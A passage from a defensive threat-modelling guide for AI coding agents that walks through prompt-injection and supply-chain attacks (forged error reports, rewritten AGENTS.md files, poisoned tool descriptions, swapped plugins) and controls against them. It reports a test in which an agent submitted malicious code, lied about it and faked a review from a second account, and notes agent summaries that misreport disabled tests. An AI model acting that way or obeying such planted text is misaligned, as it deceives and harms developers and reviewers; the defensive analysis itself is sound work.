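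Permission checks can also contain mistakes. GMO Flatt Security found that the integration that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in response to GitHub events let every GitHub App through its permission check. A GitHub App is a type of program with its own identity on GitHub, and the check accepted even apps that an outsider had created and that had no rights in the target repository. In one mode, a second check confirmed that a human user had triggered the run, but another mode lacked this check when the researchers found the flaw. StepSecurity describes an attack on a workflow for updating version numbers that had no permission check, so any GitHub user could start it with a comment. The workflow ran the attacker's code and failed only later, when it could not authenticate to push changes.

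Even a correct check applies only to the moment it runs. CodeAnt AI describes a flaw in which a maintainer authorised a run, for instance by applying a label, but the run then read comments from the live discussion. Someone with fewer rights could change those comments before the harness assembled its input. To prevent this, the harness can save the text when the maintainer approves the run and use only that copy.

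It can also be unclear what counts as a request. Tego AI (2026) claims that Claude Tag, which connects Anthropic's model to the messaging service Slack, responded to bot messages that contained "@Claude" as typed text rather than a real Slack mention. Anthropic disputes that such messages start a session under the default configuration. Tego AI develops security products for agents, so both companies have an interest in the answer. A team can check its own configuration by posting such a message from a test bot.

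The alerts for AC-02 depend on the harness recording which account wrote each piece of text in the input. If a session includes an outsider's comment and then changes the payment code, the security engineer can see who wrote the text the model received. The alert doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, and it won't help if the outsider has taken over a maintainer's account.

### Forged messages from genuine services

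AC-03 can occur even when the harness has connected to the right server. For example, Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it include a public identifier, called a DSN, in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The DSN permits only sending reports, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish, but anyone who copies it can send reports too.

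Tenet Security's post *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack that Tenet calls "agentjacking". Researchers sent false reports that looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks the agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches one of these reports through Sentry's MCP server and follows its advice. In Tenet's tests, agents ran code from a package that Tenet controlled, with the developer's privileges. Checking the server's certificate would not have helped, because the server really was Sentry's. The report's authorship was forged, and nobody had verified it.

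Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, writes that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets, with an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It isn't clear what the 100 refers to. Tenet's post mentions more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors "in controlled testing", while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* mentions assistants at more than 100 companies. If 100 is the number of attempts, about 85 succeeded, but if it is the number of successes, there were about 118 attempts. Muncaster doesn't give separate rates for each agent or explain how Tenet chose its targets.

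Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a DSN that would accept false reports. This number measures exposure and may include organisations that have never connected a coding agent to Sentry. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says the validation period ended on 17 June, although Muncaster had published the same number on 11 June.

All of these figures come from Tenet, a vendor that specialises in the security of AI agents. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), which reported the company's launch, appeared eight days after the post. The 85% is best read as a claim about Tenet's own test conditions. The route is easier to accept, because it needs only a public DSN and a model that sometimes follows text in a tool result.

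Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media. Like any filter, it can miss an attack that is worded differently. Muncaster reports that agents ran the planted code even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

If the invoicing company connects an error tracker to its harness, it should add a flow to the diagram and treat the reports as anonymous text, like the contributor's issue. The harness can label each tool result by who could have written it rather than by which server delivered it. The proxy can limit the package registry to packages and versions that the project already lists, so a forged report can't introduce a new one unless a developer approves it. The same limit applies to packages whose names deliberately imitate popular ones. The harness's configuration can give the exact address of each MCP server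 and refuse all others. Altered versions of genuine plugins fall under tampering.

An agent sometimes needs a new package for good reasons, so some refused requests will be harmless. The security engineer can sort them more quickly if the alert includes the text the agent read just before each request.

### The developer's own credentials

In AC-04, the agent or the thief has the developer's real credentials and doesn't need to forge anything. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) gives a harmless example. Claude Code produced a change for the Gastown project, which was submitted under kody-w's GitHub account. The description disclosed Claude Code's role, and the maintainers merged the change. kody-w still thinks the account influenced their decision, because they saw a human profile with real projects behind it.

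A thief with the same credentials would get the same trust. Okta describes how a group called TeamPCP used access to software-building tools to spread malware that collected package registry tokens, cloud credentials, Git credentials and SSH keys. If a developer keeps a permanent token in a file that the agent's commands can read, the developer, the agent and any hostile package can all use it, and the code host will record the same name for all of them.

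Permanent credentials are common among AI agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat of Token Security reports his company's finding that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. About 65% of the chatbots had never been used, yet their credentials still worked. These figures also come from a vendor, and they cover chatbots, not coding agents. Apelblat attributes the use of permanent credentials to convenience, speed and fragmented ownership, which could easily lead a hurried software team to do the same.

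The invoicing company gives the agent its own account on the code host, so the agent's actions appear under that account in the host's record. For each session, the credential broker obtains a token that works for one repository and expires after an hour. The broker also records the token's session and the developer who started it, so the company can identify the person the agent acted for. A thief who copies the token after 20 minutes has 40 minutes to use it, whereas a forgotten permanent key can remain useful for years.

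Short-lived tokens shift part of the problem of establishing who acted to the service that issues them. In Tenki's account of Claude Code's GitHub integration, the workflow requested a signed identity token stating which workflow was running in which repository, then exchanged it for a token that could read and write code, issues and workflows. Anyone who stole the credentials for the first request could make the same exchange. The identity token would still describe the workflow correctly, but it wouldn't show that someone else was presenting it.

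A separate account also makes unusual activity much easier to define. Developers work at odd hours and while travelling, so alerts based on time or location will often be false for their accounts. The agent's account should be active only during a session and only through the company's proxy. If the code host records activity from another address, or when no session is open, the security engineer has good reason to revoke the token immediately.

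These alerts don't detect an agent that misuses its access during a normal session. Tenet points out that every step in the Sentry attack was authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports a later Tenet technique in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic using access they already have.

### What an agent identity can establish

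*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's identity include more than an account and a token. It describes four layers: a fingerprint of the model and its origin, a fingerprint of its behaviour over time, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human. The paper's threat model uses STRIDE and defines repudiation as an owner not accepting responsibility for what an agent did. This is a useful addition to the older definitions because a developer who says "the agent did that" may be right, but someone still started the session and chose its permissions.

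Ramil and colleagues argue that existing standards cover only part of this. They agree with earlier researchers that OAuth is too coarse for agents that exist briefly and act very often. SPIFFE, a standard that gives programs in cloud systems cryptographic identities, can confirm which machine or container is running, but not which model is running there or whether that model behaves as expected.

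Their own design is for open networks without a trusted central authority, such as financial markets where people trade with automated agents. Their threat model excludes stolen employee credentials. The invoicing company can act as the authority for its own agents, so it needs the delegation part of the design most. It would struggle to use the model fingerprint, because the model runs at an outside provider and the company has no copy to examine.

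No identity scheme can rule out prompt injection, because an agent that has read a forged error report still has the same model, key and delegation. A behavioural fingerprint might reveal the injection, but a coding agent's behaviour also changes whenever it gets a new kind of task.

### Commits that nobody can attribute

Git lets the person making a commit enter any author name and email address. ramimac's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that an attacker made under the name of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of Vercel. GitHub shows Rauch's picture beside the commit because it selects the picture by email address. The commit's URL also makes it appear to belong to a project that never merged it.

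Agents more often cause confusion because nobody has marked their work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports on a mathematics project in which language-model sessions generated all 2,778 commits. Accounts named after agents made 464 of them, and another 324 came from human accounts but listed an agent as co-author. The other 1,990, or 71.6%, had neither marker, so anyone who assumed that unmarked commits were human would have misattributed all of them.

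*Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a similar problem in a research dataset, where 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained explicit agent identifiers. It also describes a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said AI tools had only provided autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

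A team can investigate unmarked work by looking for an agent's habits. *AgenTag* (2026) presents a method that identifies agents by their behaviour after removing the text in which they name themselves. The method can learn to recognise a new agent from a few labelled examples. It could help a team decide which commits to look at first, but its results would be poor evidence against a colleague, because people edit agents' code and agents often follow the style of the surrounding code.

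The invoicing company can get stronger evidence from signed commits. A program signs a commit by using a private key to compute a signature from the commit's exact content, including the files, the author line and the link to the previous commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The agent and each developer have separate keys. The broker signs the agent's commits outside the sandbox and records the session, so the team must add a flow from the shell to the broker to its diagram. Developers sign a merge after reviewing it. The code host refuses anything without a valid signature. Kohnfelder and Garg make a similar point about messages, which are vulnerable if they are unsigned or if the recipient accepts them without verifying their signatures.

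A valid signature proves that somebody or something with access to the key signed this exact content, but not that the key's owner wrote or even read it. If the agent's commands can use a developer's key, the agent's commits will carry that developer's valid signature, which is worse than no signature because people will trust it. Even with a valid signature, the author line can be false, because the signing program accepts any name there. A signature also doesn't show that the code is safe, since the broker would sign a commit containing a hidden flaw just as it would sign the date fix.

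Every night, a script compares the merged commits with the session records. It reports, for example, a commit with the agent's signature but no matching session record, or a commit with a developer's signature that exactly matches a change the agent produced an hour earlier. The second case may be legitimate, because developers are free to copy an agent's work. The script will probably miss copied work if the developer edits it before signing.

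### Designing the log

Many of these checks rely on a log of what the agent did. For the date bug, each record could contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Session 4127, issue 212, "correct the due date" | Whether the action belonged to the request |
| Model and harness version | The exact version of each | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
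| Input sources | The issue, its author's account, the instruction file and a hash of each text | Which text could have influenced the action |
| Exact command | The full command with all its arguments, and any secrets masked | What the harness sent to the shell |
| Approval | The rule that allowed it, or the person who approved it and what the prompt displayed | Who permitted the action |
| Identity | The agent's account, the token's serial number and the developer's account | Who acted, and for whom |
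| Result | Success or failure, and the files changed | What came of the command |
| Time | The log server's clock and a sequence number | The order of events, and any gaps |

The log should include refused and failed actions as well as successful ones. One of Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of repudiation is an attempted break-in that goes unnoticed because the system doesn't record failed logons. Another is a user who deletes sensitive files, "inadvertently or maliciously", on a system that doesn't record access to them. Without a record of deletions, a team couldn't find out whether an agent had deleted a colleague's branch.

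Since the harness can't observe what a program does after launch, the host operating system should also record the processes in the sandbox. Commercial products may not provide enough detail either. In its study of Claude Tag, Tego AI complained that the existing history and audit interfaces gave limited visibility, so it is worth checking what a product can export before buying it.

If the log were a file in the workspace, any sandboxed command could edit it, and an agent might delete it while tidying up. Append-only storage on the security team's server prevents both, but an attacker who took over the harness could still send false records from then on, or stop sending records. The proxy and the code host keep their own records, so the attacker would have to falsify those too.

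A hash chain reveals changes to old records, even by someone who gets into the log server. A hash is a short value that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. In a chain, the calculation for each record also includes the previous record's hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i*, *hᵢ* is its hash and *H* is the hash function. Suppose, for example, that each record is a single number, the starting value is 1, and *H*(*h*, *r*) is the last three digits of 31*h* + *r*. An intruder changes the second record from 45 to 46 to hide a request to an unknown address.

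| Record | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads the issue | 12 | 043 | 12 | 043 |
| 2. The shell requests an address | 45 | 378 | 46 | 379 |
| 3. The agent edits the date function | 30 | 748 | 30 | 779 |
| 4. The shell pushes the branch | 8 | 196 | 8 | 157 |

If the intruder changes only the record, its stored hash of 378 no longer matches the calculated one. If the intruder replaces that hash with 379, the third record's hash fails to match, and the same happens with each later record as the hashes are replaced. Someone with full control of the server could recalculate all the hashes, but the last one would then be 157 instead of 196, and a copy of the original value in a separate account would expose the change. Two numbers with the same hash are easy to find in this small example, but real logs use functions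 such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Without the separate copy, an intruder could also delete the last record and leave a valid chain. If the server sends out its latest hash every five minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last five minutes of records without causing a mismatch. The chain can't show that a record was false when the harness wrote it, or that the harness never sent one. A gap in the harness's sequence numbers would show that a record was lost on the way to the server, but wouldn't expose an action the harness never numbered.

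### Summaries that don't match the record

At the end of a session, the agent usually writes a summary, and a busy developer may read little else. In AC-07, the agent reports in its summary for the date bug that all the tests pass, but the log shows that it had turned off a failing test. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model generates the summary in the same way as its other text, perhaps from a session record that the harness has shortened. A planted instruction could also cause the model to leave something out.

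A more extreme case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code and claimed the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. It also used a second GitHub account to say that another user had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request, and AISI's preliminary investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

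AISI had given the agent full internet access and turned off its cybersecurity guardrails, so this case doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent misdescribes its work. Demir settled the question by testing the code himself, a method that applies more widely. The two accounts that defended the code belonged to the same agent. A rule requiring two reviewers gives little protection if one party can create both accounts, which is another reason to count only reviews from accounts the company has issued to different people.

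The invoicing company's harness fills in the factual part of each pull request from its records: the files changed, the packages installed, the commands that failed and the tests the agent skipped. A separate build server runs the full test suite on the pushed branch. The agent writes only the explanation of the change. A script then compares any factual claims in that explanation with the records and blocks the merge if they disagree.

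The script can check a claim that all the tests passed, but not a claim that the new date function is easier to maintain. The company could use a second model to look for subtler contradictions. That model would also read text that an attacker might have influenced, so its answer can add a warning but should never remove one.

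## Tampering: changes to instructions, dependencies and code

An attacker can tamper with an agent's configuration, what it reads, what it installs or what it produces. Even an agent with a verified identity and a complete log can follow an altered instruction or install an altered package. Tampering accounts for 22 of the invoicing company's 92 questions.

Bug reports and error messages, the instruction file, dependencies and the agent's own code need different controls because they legitimately change at different rates. Bug reports and error messages reach the agent all day, so the team can't freeze them. The instruction file might change once a month, and a colleague can review it each time. Maintainers publish new versions of packages and plugins whenever they like, but the team decides when to adopt them. The agent's own code is supposed to change, so the team has to check each change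 before using it.

| Identifier | What the attacker alters | Abuse case | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-08 | Configuration | A dependency rewrites the agent's instruction file | Read-only configuration, loaded from a protected branch | File-integrity monitoring |
| AC-09 | Installed code | A plugin's files differ from the version the team reviewed | Content hashes checked at load time; pinned versions with a waiting period | Nightly comparison of installed files with a clean copy |
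| AC-10 | Text the agent reads | An MCP server changes a tool's description to steer the agent | The harness accepts only approved descriptions | Alert when a tool receives data the task doesn't need |
| AC-11 | Code the agent produces | A harmful change to code, tests or build files reaches review | Protected branches and independent tests | Comparison of the diff with the task; rebuilds from clean sources |

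All four records carry the letter T.

### A dependency that rewrites the instruction file

AC-08 is based on a demonstration that NVIDIA's AI Red Team published in April 2026 in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The researchers wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and depended on a malicious library they had also written. They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI", without giving it internet access.

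Codex opened a new isolated environment for the task, and the build step ran the library there. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex and behaved normally anywhere else, so a developer who tried it on a laptop would have noticed nothing. Inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, and avoid mentioning the pause in commit messages or the pull request's description. Codex treated the file as project guidance and inserted the pause.

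As the file instructed, Codex also added a comment beside the pause, with instructions for any AI summariser to leave out the pause and describe the developer's original request. The comment was meant to influence the separate agent that writes pull-request summaries. A reviewer who relied on a summary that followed these instructions would expect only a new greeting, although the diff (the line-by-line list of changes) showed both the pause and the comment.

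According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA itself stresses that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment.

The demonstration supports much of OpenAI's reply. The library was part of the finished program, so it could have paused for five minutes by itself whenever the program ran. It could also have edited the source files in the workspace directly. Any control that keeps hostile libraries out would prevent all of this, with or without an agent.

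But the reply does not account for how long the damage can last. Removing a hostile library normally ends its influence, but a change the agent has written into the source code remains, with a reviewer's approval. The agent can also adapt the change to code the attacker has never seen. This matters most for libraries that only the tests use. Such a library never reaches customers, but an agent that follows its instructions can alter code that does. The invoicing company should therefore treat AC-08 as a compromised dependency plus a further abuse case, and protecting the instruction file is an easy way to remove the further abuse case.

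### Keeping the configuration read-only

The company's sandbox already gives the shell read-only access to the instruction file. That would not have stopped NVIDIA's library, which created a new file. Codex accepts instruction files anywhere in its environment, so making one file read-only doesn't stop a library from creating another in a different folder.

It is better for the harness to load instructions only from a protected branch, which accepts only reviewed changes, and to ignore any instruction files in the workspace. The agent can still suggest changes to the instructions, but they take effect only after a colleague has merged them. The permission rules, the hooks, the list of MCP servers and the plugin folders need the same protection.

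The operating system should enforce the read-only setting, because a harness that checks file names can be wrong about which file it is writing to. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. It relies on symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A hostile repository can include a link that has a harmless name but points to a sensitive file outside the workspace. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the agent identified the link's target in its reasoning as its own settings file, but the approval prompt showed only an edit to "project settings.json". Windsurf, another assistant, wrote the change to disk before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared.

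Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit. That argument is hard to accept when the approval prompt didn't name the file that would change. Current versions of Claude Code do check where a symbolic link leads. An operating system follows the link before it checks permissions, so a file it has set as read-only stays protected whatever the link is called.

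File-integrity monitoring detects tampering by storing hashes of important files and raising an alert when one changes. NVIDIA recommends it for AGENTS.md. The monitor must also report new files, or it would have missed the one in NVIDIA's demonstration. It must also run in the agent's environment. If the harness creates a fresh environment for each task and deletes it afterwards, a monitor on the developer's laptop won't detect the altered file.

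None of this helps if the original file is hostile. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes project maintainers who object to coding agents and have put harmful instructions in their own AGENTS.md files. The maintainers of jqwik, a testing library, made the library's output include an instruction to delete all jqwik tests, and hid it from human readers with terminal control characters. According to Hackaday, it's unclear whether any agent has obeyed. Write protection would preserve a hostile AGENTS.md, and it has no effect on jqwik's instruction, which reaches the agent as command output. When a developer opens a customer's sample project, the invoicing company's harness should treat the instruction file as ordinary text and leave the project's hooks switched off.

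### A plugin that differs from the reviewed version

A plugin extends a harness with instructions, scripts or connections to tool servers. Developers find plugins through a marketplace, a catalogue that records where to download each one. The catalogue can pin a plugin to one commit by giving the commit's 40-character hash. Pinning is supposed to guarantee that every user gets the version somebody reviewed.

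The security company AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026 that four major agents did not enforce this guarantee. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how an attacker could silently replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, perhaps by publishing a useful plugin and waiting, or by taking over someone else's.

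Suppose the invoicing company has reviewed a code-formatting plugin at a commit whose hash begins with 9f3c. The harness asks Git for that hash, but Git also accepts branch names there, and some code hosts let a repository's owner use that hash as a branch name. Git may then return the branch's latest commit, whose hash begins with 41ab, instead of the reviewed one. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the agents never checked which commit they received. The request named the right hash and Git reported no error, so the installation appeared to work. Gemini CLI had a related fault at a different point in the download.

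After the download, the harness checks which Git commit is active. It finds 41ab instead of the expected 9f3c and does not load the plugin. A stricter harness hashes every file itself and compares the hashes with a list from the review. If it does this each time it loads the plugin, it will also detect files changed after installation. The comparison has to reject extra files as well as altered ones, since a plugin may run any script in its folder.

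Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty download. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the attacker's code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier and done nothing since.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June |
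| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the program and would not fix it |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages. The new check appears in the Codex change log but not in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179. Digital Matters also found no CVE number, the public identifier that many security teams use to look up known flaws. A team that updates its agents only for security problems listed in release notes or a CVE entry would have had no reason to install Anthropic's fix.

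GitHub responded that its platform already blocks branch and tag names that imitate commit hashes. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. AIR says Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow such branches. A company that used Claude Code with plugins only from GitHub was therefore much less exposed than AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected", suggests. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says protected its customers, so it benefits from alarm about the flaw. The claim that the check was missing is well supported, because OpenAI's change log records adding it.

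AIR argues that no marketplace can repair the flaw, because the check has to happen in the agent. Until a fixed version exists, a team can switch off automatic plugin updates and copy reviewed plugins into a repository it controls, where outsiders cannot rename branches.

### When the reviewed version is already hostile

A matching hash shows that the files are the ones somebody reviewed, but the reviewer may have misunderstood them. In an earlier experiment, AIR published a skill, a set of instructions that teaches an agent a task, and it reached about 26,000 agents. Aviatrix, a network security company, writes that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The skill was a demonstration and collected only users' email addresses. Aviatrix also warns about skills that link to outside pages, because an author can change such a page after the review and the skill's hashes will still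 match. The invoicing company's egress proxy reduces this risk by blocking pages on unlisted sites.

Once an agent has loaded a hostile skill, the model's judgement offers little protection. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 skill files they had designed to cause harm. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. These rates apply only once a skill is loaded and don't measure how common hostile skills are.

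A skill can also lead the agent to install other software. SentinelOne warns that developers can rarely see how a plugin's skills determine which dependencies to use or where those dependencies come from. The proxy's limit on new packages applies here too, because it doesn't depend on why the agent requests a package.

Waiting before adopting a new release gives other people time to find problems with it. The team pins every dependency to an exact version and adopts a new version only after it has been public for, say, seven days. Beatmask describes a tampered release of the coding assistant Cline that had roughly 4,000 downloads and stayed online for about eight hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it.

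The wait works only if somebody else discovers the tampering before it ends. A library like NVIDIA's, which did nothing unusual outside one vendor's environment, could go unnoticed for much longer than a week. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody needs the authority to make exceptions. An attacker may exploit that by labelling a hostile release as an urgent fix, so the person who grants the exception should confirm the fix with a source other than the package's release notes.

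If a tampered version gets in, restoring the old one is only part of the repair. Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* describes how attackers altered a Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a widely used build server, in the official marketplace. Checkmarx told users to return to a version from December 2025, and told anyone who had installed the altered version to replace every secret the build machine could access.

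### Tool descriptions that steer the agent

When a harness connects to an MCP server, the server sends the name, description and expected inputs of each of its tools. The harness copies these into the model's input, so an instruction hidden in a description reaches the model even if the agent never calls that tool. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning. In AC-10, an attacker takes over the invoicing company's issue server and rewrites the description of its search tool to make the agent include private settings with each search.

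Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, applied STRIDE to five parts of an MCP system and listed 57 threats. They scored the threats for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. Such scores depend on the scorer's judgement, but this one gave the researchers a reason to test tool poisoning in practice.

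Researchers tried four types of tool-poisoning attack on seven MCP clients, the programs or parts of a harness that connect to servers. Gemini CLI used its own model and the other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences among those six could not come from the choice of model. Five of the seven did no static validation, meaning they passed tool descriptions to the model without inspecting them. The MCP specification doesn't require any inspection.

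Users could also miss stolen data in approval prompts. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every value the agent was about to send, but long values ran past the edge of the window. In one demonstration, the poisoned description made the agent put stolen credentials in an extra field, where a user would see them only by scrolling sideways.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, the same model behaved differently in different clients, so the choice of client matters. They conclude that it matters more than the choice of model, but showing that would also require testing different models in the same client. They cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, that did vary the model. It ran 1,312 test cases on 20 agents, and attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time. Even the model that refused most often did so in less than 3% of cases. Vendors have since released newer models, so a team should run its own tests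 before relying on either set of numbers.

For AC-10, the invoicing company's harness computes a hash of all the tool definitions when the platform engineer approves a server. If the server later sends different definitions, the harness disconnects it and shows the engineer what has changed. This protects against definitions that become malicious after approval, but not against descriptions that were already poisoned when the engineer approved the server. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. The engineer therefore has to read the complete text before approving a server, including any part that the harness's settings page cuts off.

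The hash also doesn't cover the program behind the description, which can change while the description stays the same. The company can reduce this risk by running its own pinned copy of the server. Tool responses are even harder to control because they differ every time, so there is no approved copy to compare them with. The forged error reports sent through Sentry were tool responses.

For detection, the harness can compare what the agent sends to a tool with what the tool needs. A search for the date bug takes only a few words, so the harness should alert the security engineer if the agent sends forty lines that match the settings file. An attacker can get around a simple size limit by sending a little at a time, and the comparison is much less useful for a tool that legitimately receives whole files.

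### Harmful changes that reach review

AC-11 covers harmful changes to source code, tests or build files, whether a planted instruction, a hostile package or the agent's own mistake caused them. Suppose the pull request for the date bug changes four files:

| Changed file | Relation to the task | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The date function | Expected | A developer reviews it |
| A new test for 31 January | Expected | A developer reviews it, and the build server also runs the old tests |
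| An older date test, which the agent has switched off | Unexplained | The merge stops until a developer approves the reason |
| The build script, with one new line | Unexplained | The merge stops and the security engineer gets an alert |

A script can produce most of this table by comparing the changed files with the files the task is likely to need. But it would have missed the pause in NVIDIA's demonstration, because the greeting and the pause were in the same file. Somebody also has to compare the changed lines with the task, which would show that a five-minute pause has nothing to do with a greeting. The hardest case is a harmful line that looks like part of the fix, such as one in a date function that gives one customer an extra month to pay.

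Reviewers also need to see the whole diff. A report in Russian, OpenNET's *Атакующим удалось добавить незамеченный вредоносный код в репозиторий Plone*, describes an attack on Plone, a free content management system, that involved no coding agent. The attackers stole a developer's access token and used a force push, which replaces a branch's history, to insert a commit with a false December date. The commit looked like routine preparation for a test release, but it also added hostile code to a file that runs during the build. The attackers put this code on the same line as a legitimate operation, after enough spaces to push it out of view. GitHub's website also didn't show the change until the reader clicked "Load Diff".

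The code never reached a Plone release. The developers afterwards blocked force pushes to their main branches and tags, a basic setting for protected branches. The invoicing company's code host also refuses direct pushes to the main branch and requires approval from a developer who did not start the agent's session. To detect hidden text, the company's script flags very long lines and any file that the review page collapses.

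Branch protection fails if a token can override it. Pillar Security describes an attack on an Aqua Security repository in which the attacker used a stolen token to push two commits straight to the protected main branch. The attacker also deleted 97 releases, along with the checksums users would need to verify their copies. All of this took less than 45 minutes. No token that an automated process can use should be exempt from the branch rules, and a company should keep a copy of its releases and their hashes in a separate account.

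Even viewing a diff carries some risk if the reviewer opens the agent's working copy. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) reports a flaw in a desktop Git program that let a repository's settings run an attacker's code when a developer viewed a file's changes. GitLab found similar weaknesses in several widely used coding agents. A normal clone doesn't copy a repository's local Git settings, so reviewing the pushed branch on the code host's website avoids this attack. Other files that the agent writes and host tools later run fall under elevation of privilege.

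Independent tests check what the code does, which someone reading it can misjudge. They are independent only if the agent can't rewrite them, so the build server takes the existing tests from the protected branch and runs them on the agent's code. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the hostile file told the agent to leave out the developer's requested change. A test for the new greeting would have failed, even if nobody had thought to test for a pause. Sometimes an old test is wrong, such as one that expects the due date of 3 March. The agent then has good reason to change it, and a developer has to confirm the new date. Tests also can't reveal harm that occurs only under conditions nobody tried.

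The last control is to rebuild the program from clean sources. The build server starts with an empty machine, fetches the merged commit and the pinned packages, verifies their hashes and builds the program without using any file from the agent's workspace. A second server does the same, and a script compares the two results. A difference may mean that someone tampered with one of the servers, but many build tools also insert the current time into their output. The team has to remove such variations before the comparison is useful. The comparison can't detect a hostile line in the merged commit or a pinned package, because both servers will include it and their results will match.

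## Information disclosure: secrets and private code leaving the sandbox

Preventive controls have to act before data leaves the sandbox, because nobody can recall a secret that a stranger has copied. Disclosure differs in this way from tampering, which a team can usually repair by restoring the original file.

A coding agent can leak data only if the agent or a program it runs can read sensitive data, something causes it to send that data, and a route exists to someone with no right to it. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak, so the team can choose the one it can remove most completely.

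| Condition | Controls that act on it | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read sensitive data | Restricted reads and a credential broker remove it for secrets | The source code, which the agent needs |
| Something causes the sending | Training, filters and written security rules reduce it, but none removes it | Reworded instructions, hostile packages and the agent's own mistakes |
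| A route out exists | Default denial, narrow egress rules and review before publication remove most routes | Sites the task needs, and the model provider |

The agent can fix a date function without seeing the key to the company's payment service, so the company can store the key where the agent can't access it. But the agent has to read the function's code to fix it, so protecting the code depends mostly on blocking the ways it could leave the sandbox.

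| Identifier | Abuse case | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-12 | A hostile package or a planted instruction takes a secret from a file or environment variable | Restricted reads; secrets held by the broker | Decoy credentials; the paid service's access log |
| AC-13 | Private code leaves in requests to a site the proxy permits | Egress rules for account, repository and method | Alerts on refused requests and unusual traffic volume |
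| AC-14 | The agent puts a confidential fact in a public commit or pull request | A person reviews everything before publication | Secret scanning of public repositories |
| AC-15 | Logs or the model provider keep sensitive data | Masking, short retention and fewer files within the agent's reach | Searches of the logs for secrets; provider access logs |

All four records carry the letter I.

### How often agents send the data

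*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured data theft in poisoned repositories. The researchers added hostile code to 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four ordinary tasks. A theft counted as successful if a mock server received a planted secret. Across 1,920 runs, the theft succeeded in 45.5% of the runs where the task was running the tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

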